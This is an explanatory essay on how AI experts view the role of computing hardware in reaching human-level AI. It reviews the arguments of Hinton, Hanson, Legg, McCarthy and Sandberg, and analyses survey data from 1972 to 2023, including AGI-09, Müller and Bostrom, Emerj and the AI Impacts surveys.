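# What AI experts say about computing hardware and the arrival of human-level AI

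## Why more computing power might or might not bring human-level AI sooner

Computing power is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence (AI), along with data and algorithms, the methods that turn data into a working program. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network on examples, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The price of arithmetic has fallen for as long as electronic computers have existed, and for much of that time people have disagreed about whether cheaper computing would lead to a machine as capable as a person. Pollsters, academics and forecasting organisations have asked AI experts versions of this question, but the versions and the meanings of the words in them differ more than they seem to.

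### The terms

Compute is the computation that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI systems. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes total operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), from hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. A project may need a lot of one and hardly any of the other. ZeRO, a 2020 technique for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop, but testing it required hardware capable of about 50,000 trillion operations per second. The Transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are based, took roughly 4 × 10^19 operations but only one machine with eight graphics chips.

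Hardware price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. Barnett cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that it improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year for the chips that train AI. In his own data, the computation used to develop new algorithms grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding algorithms that needed almost none. Cheaper chips cannot account for all of that growth, so developers must also have been spending more. An expert who says that "more compute" matters may therefore mean falling prices or rising budgets, which can change independently.

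"Human-level AI" refers loosely to several targets. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Another is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the research group AI Impacts defines in its surveys as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Survey respondents can give a much later date for this strict standard than for a weaker one.

The Singularity is a hypothetical period of very fast technological change that follows the creation of machines more intelligent than people. Its usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* as the acceleration that might begin once AI systems can design and build more capable ones. The Singularity may or may not happen after people build human-level AI.

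The distance between the two shows up clearly in Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of a talk with Carl Shulman. Sandberg breaks a common "hardware argument" into steps:

1. Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors on a chip, will lead to cheap processors with the capacity of a human brain by, for example, 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, people will need at most another 30 years to build human-level AI.
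3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion, which therefore arrives by 2070.

Sandberg found the forecast about processors "pretty plausible" and the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion moderately plausible. Critics usually attack the step in between, from processors to human-level AI, and the surveys mostly address that step too. An expert who thinks cheaper chips would hasten human-level AI may still reject the explosion. Hardware helps people build human-level AI, and once they have it, hardware determines how many copies they can run. But an explosion may not even require more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defends the view that software progress alone could plausibly produce one.

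### How more hardware could help

Most directly, more computing power lets a developer train a network with more parameters on more data, or let a finished network work longer on each problem. Nobody knows how far this can improve performance. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) leaves open how the performance of a general AI would grow with extra hardware, and raises the possibility that some tasks only become feasible above a certain amount. If performance rises faster than cost, AI might first match human value for money in a very expensive system. A machine costing a thousand times as much as a human worker might do a thousand times the work before a machine costing the same as one worker could match that worker.

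The history of backpropagation, a method of training a network with several layers by passing its errors backwards through them, offers some support for the idea that more computing power could bring human-level AI sooner. Several people invented the method independently in the 1970s and 1980s, but by the 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, listed four causes of its early failure in his 2015 slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were "millions of times too slow", and researchers had set the networks' starting values badly and used the wrong function inside each artificial neuron.

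Hinton's "millions" is a loose figure. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a transcript from his 2012 course, the computers are only "thousands of times too slow". The broader claim that computers were far too slow is still believable. In an oral history from Web of Stories, one of the people behind the computer company Thinking Machines also recalls that its computer was thousands of times too slow for neural networks. But two of Hinton's four reasons are mistakes of method, which faster chips alone do not correct.

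The breakthrough that revived the field also came from a mix of hardware and ideas. In a 2012 contest to recognise objects in photographs, a network from the University of Toronto made errors on 16.4% of images, against 26.1% for the best rival Hinton lists. Its basic design dated from 1987, but it also had a better neuron function, a new method of reducing overfitting, and 1.2 million training images. The result can be credited mainly to hardware, since the basic design was old, or to new ideas that had adequate hardware to run on, and I doubt any analysis would settle which.

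More hardware also lets each researcher run more experiments. People improve AI methods largely by changing something, training a network, and seeing whether it does better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often give a large part of their compute to such experiments. If compute and research talent are strong complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other, a company with plenty of clever staff (or clever AI systems) but few chips will progress slowly.

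Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) that more computing power helps people search for algorithms and also lets the ones they find be less efficient. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a hundred possible programs would amount to human-level AI, and that one of them needs only 10^15 operations per second while most of the others need 10^20. On a machine that performs 10^16, researchers would have to find the most efficient program or something close to it. On a machine that performs 10^20, nearly any of the hundred would do, so researchers would have a better chance of finding one even if they were no more skilled than before.

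The economist Robin Hanson went further and proposed that hardware drives the discovery of algorithms in general. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post from about 2013, he noted that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades and that algorithms seemed to have improved at a roughly similar rate. He asked why the rates would be similar when huge coordinated companies make the hardware, while many small groups, copying one another, make the algorithms. He considered several common causes, such as the digital nature of both technologies. The explanation that fitted what he had heard about algorithm design was that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on weak machines. Better machines let people try more of these ideas, and some turn out to work.

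People can test Hanson's explanation. The speed of a single processor had stopped rising quickly while parallel hardware kept improving, so if he is right, progress should slow for algorithms that run one step at a time but not for parallel ones. His explanation also implies that governments wanting better software would do well to subsidise hardware. Hanson later added a second possibility, that people may already know the better algorithms but these are only worth using on machines large enough to handle their overhead.

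Some recent evidence fits that addition fairly well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains in training language models between 2017 and 2023 to the move from an older network design to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit of both changes grows with scale, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from using more computing power. The 88% figure relies on extrapolation. It is also better evidence that hardware affects when an idea becomes useful than that hardware produced the idea, since the Transformer's inventors needed only eight chips.

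### The case that ideas are the limit

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that, in his opinion, the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough for human-level AI "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs vast computation to match a person at a task, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. His example was chess programs, which played at grandmaster level by examining huge numbers of positions, while human players examine few. He also reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

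Chess is an awkward example for McCarthy, however, because brute force beat the world champion in 1997 without the missing understanding. Legg may be right that an inefficient program arrives sooner on a later machine, even if McCarthy may also be right that an efficient one would have run on a 1977 computer. Legg's view was closer to McCarthy's than his argument suggests. In the same post, he judged that computing power probably no longer determined whether AGI was possible, and he called finding the right algorithms "the main question".

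Sandberg and Shulman suggested that more hardware might do little to speed up that search, because the necessary inventions may have to come in sequence. Each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, and 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. By Sandberg's account, hardware capacity had risen a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable leap in machine intelligence. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the hardware argument, argued in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* that the computation needed to solve many problems grows faster than Moore's law as the problems get bigger, so a much faster machine may be able to solve only slightly larger ones.

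The two sides disagree about how much sooner better hardware would lead to the missing idea that human-level AI needs. Suppose sufficient hardware is due in 2030 and the idea in 2045, and human-level AI requires both. If the idea's date is fixed, getting the hardware in 2027 changes nothing, because human-level AI still arrives in 2045. Legg and Hanson would answer that the date is not fixed, because better hardware brings the idea forward or allows a cruder idea to work. In this example, better hardware could move the idea's date forward by anything from zero to fifteen years.

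Sandberg and Shulman thought that if human-level AI is held up by a shortage of ideas, extra computing power might not change when it arrives but could speed up what follows. Once someone found the missing idea, the owners of the hardware could immediately run many copies of the new AI, or very fast ones, because they would already have far more computing power than the minimum needed. Sandberg and Shulman called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and expected it to make any intelligence explosion sudden.

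Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the main training phase of language models, all used in two prominent open systems, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed even if their developers had been limited to eight H100s, a type of high-end AI chip, or to the total operations used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This favours McCarthy's side, with some caveats. Barnett could count only published experiments, so the failed attempts behind the innovations are missing, and checking that an idea still works at large scale often takes far more computing power than first demonstrating it. His catalogue also covers only improvements to known systems, and finding a missing ingredient of human-level AI might take less computing power than any of them, or much more.

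Researchers tend to see ideas as the harder part of AI research. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), optimists and sceptics alike distinguished between thinking up research and carrying it out, and often expected AI to find the thinking harder. Two of them said the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones. More computing power could help somewhat with this, since the surest way to tell is often to run the experiment. In a 2020 interview, *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything*, Hinton said that the field needed both "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale.

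### Four questions that surveys have asked

Surveys have approached all this through questions of four kinds.

**What caused past progress?** Respondents divide the credit between hardware and other causes, but hardware's share depends on how the gain is measured. Hanson quotes a production-planning benchmark in which the calculation became 43 million times faster over 15 years. A factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and a factor of 43,000 from better algorithms. Counted in factors of ten, hardware accounted for about two-fifths of the gain.

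AI Impacts has asked what would have happened if hardware had become cheaper more slowly. The progress lost need not match hardware's share of the credit. On the planning benchmark, hardware gets two-fifths of the credit for a 43-million-fold speed-up, but without faster processors the speed-up would be only 43,000-fold, a loss of 99.9%. In real life the loss might be smaller, because people adapt. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that need less compute.

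The effect of more hardware now depends on what is scarce, which may differ from what was scarce ten years ago and may vary between laboratories. A related question is what more money would do. Experts in a survey reported by h+ Magazine (2010) gave dates for AI milestones "without massive additional funding", but funding pays for people as well as machines, so those dates don't isolate the effect of hardware.

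**Is scaling enough?** Scaling means using more compute and data with broadly the same methods. In its 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked whether scaling would be enough to reach human-level AI. A respondent who answered "no" may still think more compute is necessary.

Lena, a hypothetical researcher, works on machine translation. Over ten years, her system's serious errors have fallen from 20 to 5 per hundred sentences. She credits larger models on cheaper chips with removing ten of those errors and better methods with removing five, so when asked in a survey what caused the progress, she rates hardware "very important". She thinks that if chips had stayed expensive, she would have worked harder on methods and removed eight errors instead of fifteen. More chips now would probably reduce the errors from 5 to 3. Asked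 whether scaling is enough for human-level AI, she answers "No", because she believes that such a machine must keep learning from its own experience and that nobody yet knows how to build one that does.

Lena's four answers are consistent, but they don't show whether more chips would bring human-level AI sooner. That depends on whether the chips would help someone find the missing method. Her colleague Tom could reverse her pattern of answers just as consistently. He gives algorithms most of the credit for past progress and rates hardware only "somewhat important", but he answers "yes" on scaling because he thinks the last necessary algorithm already exists.

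## Early polls and interviews, from 1972 to 2019

The people who first polled researchers about human-level AI asked when it would arrive and seldom asked about hardware. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long they expected to wait for a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the answers as percentages: 0 for 5 years, 1 for 10, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. These add up to only 62, so they are probably counts of people, in which case about 40% of those who answered would have expected to wait more than 50 years. Michie also asked about industrial spin-offs, brain research and the risk of a machine takeover. His respondents all worked in or near the field, so the poll left out outside critics. In 2007 the futurist Bruce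 Klein asked a single question online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", and the median answer fell between 2030 and 2050. His sample is much harder to interpret, since AI Impacts describes the 888 responses as coming from "friends" of an unspecified kind. Klein was an AGI enthusiast, and many of his friends probably were too.

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list the group has since extended to 20 surveys, gives the wording of many of the questions, only one of which mentions computing power. In 2005 the sociologist William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies", such as nanotechnology and biotechnology, when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. Their median answer was 2085. Because the question combined the two requirements, someone who expected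 the computing power in 2025 and the knowledge in 2085 would have given the same answer as someone who expected the reverse. The sample also over-represents experts from government, national laboratories and other sciences, and few of them worked on AI.

The organisers of AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College on the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked about knowledge separately. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of participants chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, 6% thought people already did, while half chose either "never" or a hundred years or more. The organisers framed missing knowledge as the obstacle in these questions, as John McCarthy did. They may also have asked about hardware, because Müller and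 Bostrom print the results of only three of the 39 questions asked over three days. The voters were mostly academics who did not work on AGI, together with several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students, so they probably leaned towards caution, unlike Klein's friends, who leaned towards enthusiasm.

### Asking researchers about hardware itself

On its page about marginal hardware, AI Impacts suggests several ways to find out how much a general AI would gain from more hardware, such as studying existing programs or the relationship between brain size and intelligence. It also suggests asking researchers what became possible as hardware grew, but cites no poll on that question.

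*Conversation with an AI Researcher* records a July 2017 interview with an unnamed researcher at an industry laboratory, who saw progress in machine learning as "almost entirely constrained by hardware and data". The researcher thought that an earlier generation of researchers with modern hardware and data would have reached roughly the 2017 state of the field within ten to twenty years. One of the researcher's two examples was backpropagation, which was held back for a long time by slow machines.

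The other was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The researcher attributed its fast progress to a company that noticed promising results and then put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before. Many people had instead seen a sudden leap, since Go had gone from "ten years away" to finished in a couple of years. On the researcher's account, the work would have taken nearly the expected ten years with academic budgets, and nobody could have done it much earlier because the hardware did not exist.

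Even this answer gives ideas a large role, since it implies that earlier researchers with modern machines would still have needed ten to twenty years to find and refine the methods. The interview also doesn't separate the effects of hardware and engineers in the AlphaGo example. It is about machine learning as it stood in 2017, and the step from there to human-level AI might depend more on ideas, or less. It is also one person's opinion, and someone at a company with plenty of chips has probably seen more projects succeed because of extra hardware than someone at a university has.

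AI Impacts also describes an informal survey by Robin Hanson, who from about 2012 asked around ten AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. Excluding subfields that had already passed human level, all but one of the answers were below 10%. Only one of the six people who commented on acceleration had seen any. AI Impacts calculates that at the reported pace, most subfields would need more than 200 years to reach human level.

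Hanson did not ask these experts about hardware, but he estimated that it had become a million times cheaper in four decades, or about a thousand times cheaper in 20 years. If both figures are right, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing accompanied less than a tenth of the progress needed, which counts against expecting another thousandfold fall to bring human-level AI. This evidence is weak, though, because "a tenth of the way to human ability" has no agreed meaning and some capabilities may appear only once hardware passes a threshold. Hanson's respondents were also specialists judging their own narrow fields, which would normally make people optimistic, although AI Impacts expects this bias to be smaller when people describe the past. When AI Impacts later put similar questions to a much larger group, it did not, at first look, find such long timelines.

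### The AGI-09 survey: would more money help?

The survey at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009, asked for dates for human-level AI both with and without "massive additional funding". h+ Magazine reported the dates without it. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the 21 respondents. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations. One was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

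Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), doing as well as a third-grade schoolchild, producing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. For each, they gave a best estimate and a range of dates at different levels of confidence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When some respondents asked which version of the test was meant, the organisers encouraged them to think of an hour's conversation, because a simple chatbot might get through a five-minute one.

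The organisers then asked respondents to imagine $100 billion a year going into AGI research. Because of a typing error, some saw $1 billion instead. Respondents changed their predictions by only a few years.

The respondents' reasons were mostly about people and theory. Many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, which money could not buy. One saw AGI as a matter of using earlier tools to build new ones, and thought that the tools would need time to mature even in a crash programme. Several believed that a large increase in funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Others pointed to the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded effort built around a single approach. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) say in *How long until human-level AI?*, their journal article on the survey,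 that the experts were especially sceptical of funding concentrated on a few approaches.

The answers on funding also give indirect evidence about hardware. With $100 billion a year, the field could have bought vastly more computing power than any AGI group had in 2009. Respondents who believed that a shortage of machines was holding AGI back had good reason to predict much earlier dates with that funding, but on the whole the respondents didn't. This suggests that most of them did not see computing power as the main obstacle. The inference is uncertain, because those who thought money would corrupt the field may have weighed that harm against the benefit of extra machines.

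Goertzel and colleagues argue that the scepticism was probably sincere, because these researchers would gain most from more funding. That seems partly right, but several respondents wanted modest sums spread over many groups, and they may have suspected that a giant programme would choose someone else's approach.

The organisers' one question about computing hardware was whether AGI would require quantum computing or hypercomputing. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and hypercomputers are hypothetical machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer could solve at any speed. Goertzel and colleagues list the question in their magazine article but give no result. The question is about the kind of machine AGI needs, so a respondent could answer "no" whether they thought AGI needed a million times more ordinary computing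 power or no more than was already available.

People who attend a conference on building AGI are likely to think it can be built fairly soon, and AI Impacts warns that the sample was probably highly selected for optimism. This selection affects the predicted dates more obviously than the answers on funding. But it could affect the funding answers too, because AGI in 2009 was a small specialty with its own theories, and people drawn to it may have valued theory more than the average AI researcher did.

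Two polls in 2011 added little beyond dates. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* describes an emailed poll of people at a later conference in the same series, in which 60 of more than 200 registrants answered two questions, about when AGI would appear and whether it would benefit humanity. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports 35 responses from a conference in Oxford, with a median of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Both samples over-represent people interested enough in the subject to travel to a conference.

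### Müller and Bostrom's list of research approaches

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey, which did include hardware as a possible answer. They too used the abbreviation HLMI, but defined it as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition is easier to meet than the later one from AI Impacts. They sent their questionnaire to four groups.

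| Group | Who was in it | Responses | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| AGI | Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 |
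| TOP100 | Living AI authors with the most citations | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the responses, which is why the overall median is 2040 when the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The PT-AI group was more philosophical and often critical of big claims about AI. Together these two groups supplied about two-thirds of the responses, and both had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The TOP100 group is closest to the mainstream of technical research, though its members were older and more senior than the average academic. (In its list of surveys, AI Impacts gives this group a median of 2040, which appears to be the figure for all respondents, copied into the wrong row.)

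Before asking when HLMI might arrive, Müller and Bostrom asked which "research approaches" might contribute the most to it. Respondents could tick any number of the 17 options.

| Option | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that brain research uncovers | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
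| **Faster computing hardware** | **37.3%** |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| AI systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody has discovered yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Methods modelled on evolution | 29.0% |
| Methods not listed that someone already knows | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| None, because no method will ever help | 17.8% |
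| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

Faster hardware came fifth, with about 63 responses. Its exact rank doesn't mean much, because it got only about eight fewer responses than the two options tied for second and about three more than large-scale datasets. The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five options. By ticking an option, respondents therefore meant something like that it was one of the things that might matter most.

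The other 63% may still have thought hardware important. Müller and Bostrom asked about research approaches, and AI researchers mostly buy faster chips from other people. Some respondents might have left the box empty because they took better hardware for granted. Others may have ticked an approach that needs a lot of hardware without ticking hardware itself. Whole brain emulation, for example, which means copying a brain in software, cell by cell, would need an enormous computer.

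The question still gives a rough picture of opinion just as neural networks were beginning their revival. More respondents chose cognitive science, the study of how minds work, than chose neural networks, data or hardware, the three things that scaling combines. Nearly a third also ticked methods not yet discovered. Respondents seem to have thought that new ideas were needed more than better hardware, although many evidently thought both would help.

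Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant links between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. This is weak evidence that people who ticked hardware did not generally expect its rapid improvement to bring HLMI sooner than others expected. But they don't report the comparison for hardware separately, and with 170 responses they could have missed a modest difference. Two people could also agree that hardware matters but disagree about how fast it will improve. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, except on whole brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group and nobody in the TOP100 group ticked.

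These percentages are only a rough guide, because some respondents do not seem to have read the list carefully. About 30 responses included a tick for "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven said that HLMI would never reach a 50% probability. Müller and Bostrom included the list partly to get respondents thinking about what HLMI involves before giving a date, and they describe the options as an eclectic mix and "not of much significance".

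They also asked about the next step towards a Singularity, again without mentioning hardware. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI's arrival, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The median for the 30-year question was 90% in the AGI group and 50% in the TOP100 group, so the overall figure depends heavily on who answered.

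The results may also have been affected by who declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other non-respondents shared his view, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by personal email and got three more responses. There was no sign in these responses that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three are too few to settle the question.

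### Emerj's interviews on the Singularity

Emerj, a company that studies business uses of AI, asked 32 researchers with PhDs, nearly all of them in AI, about the Singularity. Its undated article, *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, defines the Singularity as a future event in which computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, "with profound consequences for society". This roughly means AI slightly above human level, and does not require the very fast technological change that the word usually implies. Of the respondents, 45% expected the event before 2060, 34% expected it later, and 21% thought it would probably never happen.

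Emerj compared these dates with Müller and Bostrom's and concluded that its own respondents expected the Singularity earlier. Part of that comparison rests on a misreading of the 2075 median. Half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents who named a year thought HLMI was at least 90% likely to exist by 2075, but Emerj took the median to mean that half saw a 90% chance of *not* having HLMI until after 2075.

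The researchers also described in their own words how the Singularity would come about, and Emerj sorted the descriptions into categories. According to Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, 8% of responses described hardware and software gradually improving until some machine is much smarter than a person in every domain. This was the only category in which general hardware improvement was the path. The 8% is probably two people, since 8% corresponds to two responses elsewhere in the article.

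Even those two may not have had hardware in mind. Emerj illustrates the category with quotations from Keith Wiley, who expected the "capacity, generality, and complexity of AI" to rise steadily beyond human levels, and Sean Holden, who wrote about many incremental steps. Neither quotation mentions chips. The comparison with personal computers, whose memory grew from a few kilobytes to gigabytes, is Emerj's own. The respondents answered in their own words and Emerj chose the labels afterwards, so "hardware and software" may be more Emerj's phrase than theirs.

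Hardware does come up in two answers that Emerj put in a different category, "neuromorphic AI", meaning AI modelled on the brain. Roman Yampolskiy thought that a superintelligent system would most likely come from scaling deep neural networks to the size of the human brain, which Emerj took to mean about 100 trillion connections. That would take a great deal of computing power, so his answer is closer to "more hardware brings the Singularity" than anything quoted in the 8% category. Charles H. Martin hoped for a different kind of hardware, chips that imitate the functions of the brain. All three people in the neuromorphic category expected the Singularity by about the middle of the century. In the broader group that contained the 8%, which Emerj called "intelligence creep", nobody expected it by 2035 and only one person expected it between 2036 and 2060.

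With groups this small, one or two different interviewees could have reversed the pattern. Emerj acknowledges that people who believe in an early Singularity may have been more willing to answer. Sceptics also took part, including two whose answers would presumably not change with faster chips. Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher, told Emerj that "the singularity is nonsense", and Noel Sharkey said that it would never happen because machines would grow more intelligent in a different direction from humans.

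## The AI Impacts surveys: what if hardware had become cheaper more slowly?

Müller and Bostrom let respondents select faster hardware as one of the things that might bring human-level AI, but didn't ask how much difference it had made so far. AI Impacts has asked researchers that question at least three times, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents imagine that computing hardware had become cheaper more slowly than it did, and estimate how much less progress AI would have made. In the same surveys, they also estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. The two questions are separate, and the surveys give limited grounds for connecting the answers.

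### Who answered, and when they expected HLMI

The 2016 survey went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covers a rerun with researchers from the same two conferences. AI Impacts and another survey team randomly split the conferences' authors between them. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people from its share, and 17% responded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third survey, which expanded to six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). The group had working email addresses for 18,459 authors, and 15% responded. AI Impacts offered respondents $50 each because people offered money in a pilot had responded much more often.

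| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | People who answered | Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

A 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the group's 2023 survey had almost 1,200 more respondents. The announcement covers the pace of progress and the nature and effects of advanced AI. It gives no result for the hardware question and no indication that the 2024 survey repeated it, so the comparison here stops at 2023.

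These samples are much closer to the mainstream of AI research than the people who attended AGI conferences around 2010, but they still under-represent researchers in industry, whose views matter for a question about hardware. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared random samples of people who did and did not respond in 2023. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If people at companies with plenty of chips tend to consider hardware more important, the surveys may slightly understate how important the field as a whole thinks it is.

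The totals in the table are also much larger than the number of people who answered any one question. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of questions. In 2023, for example, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI, while 774 answered a similar question about the automation of every occupation. Because the selection is random, the people who get a question should resemble the other respondents. It therefore introduces no bias, but it leaves some questions with few answers.

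AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fits a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averages all the curves. The last column of the table gives the year when the average curve reaches 50%. (AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey and later recalculated it as 2060.) In the 2023 survey, the date for the occupations question was 2116, almost 70 years later than for the HLMI question, which is a reason to be careful with all of these dates.

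The HLMI question does not explicitly mention hardware. Respondents assume only that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so each of them has to guess how fast computing will become cheaper. Hardware prices still matter because HLMI is defined as doing every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that could do everything a person can, but at ten times a person's wage, would not count until it became cheaper to run. For a respondent who expects the first such machines to be expensive, cheaper hardware would bring the date forward even if it did not help the underlying research.

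The dates are weak evidence about the effect of hardware. The 50% year moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months to the next survey. At the rate Barnett cites for AI chips, computation per dollar would have risen by only about a third over that period. It seems much more likely that respondents were reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the two surveys. Those systems had used a great deal of computing power, so some respondents may have changed their minds about what computing power can do, but the surveys included no question about why their dates had moved.

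### The hardware question

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. Respondents first read that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise concept, and that they should think of it however came naturally and give approximate answers. Each then received three questions chosen at random from a set of five.

In the hardware question, respondents read that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 over the last ten years. They had to imagine that it had fallen by only a factor of 5, "around half as far on a log scale", and say what percentage less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected. Computing that cost $1,000 at the start of the decade would then have cost $200 at the end, instead of $50.

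AI Impacts could describe the smaller fall in price as around half as far because a logarithmic scale counts how many times a quantity has halved or doubled. The price halves about 4.3 times when it falls by a factor of 20, and about 2.3 times when it falls by a factor of 5, as in the imagined decade.

The other four questions are simpler. In each, respondents imagine that there had been half as much of some other input over the past decade, and again say how much less progress there would have been.

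| Input | What respondents imagined | Median answer in 2016 | Number of answers in 2016 | Median answer in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper hardware** | Costs fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% less progress | 64 | 60% less progress |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 | 50% |
| Training data | Half as much effort on larger and more available datasets | 40% | 71 | 50% |
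| Funding | Half as much money in universities and companies | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Researcher effort | Half as many researchers, of the same quality | 30% | 71 | 25% |

In 2016 hardware tied with algorithms for first place, and in 2022 it ranked first alone. A typical respondent in either year thought that AI would have made at most half as much progress if hardware prices had fallen more slowly. By contrast, most AGI-09 respondents expected that even $100 billion a year would change their dates by only a few years. However, most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys probably had in mind the machine-learning progress of the past decade, while those at AGI-09 were thinking about a breakthrough that had not happened yet.

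The medians add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022, so they can't be read as each input's share of AI progress. The totals exceed 100% because the inputs overlap and depend on each other. Funding pays for both researchers and chips, and a large dataset is of little use to a laboratory that can't afford to train on it.

Small differences between the medians don't mean much either, at least in 2016. If the population's answers were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the median of 64 answers would typically differ from the population's median by about six points. So the ten-point gap between hardware and data in 2016 could easily be due to chance, and so could much of hardware's rise from 50% to 60%. The gaps between hardware and researcher effort, 20 points in 2016 and 35 points in 2022, are harder to explain by chance.

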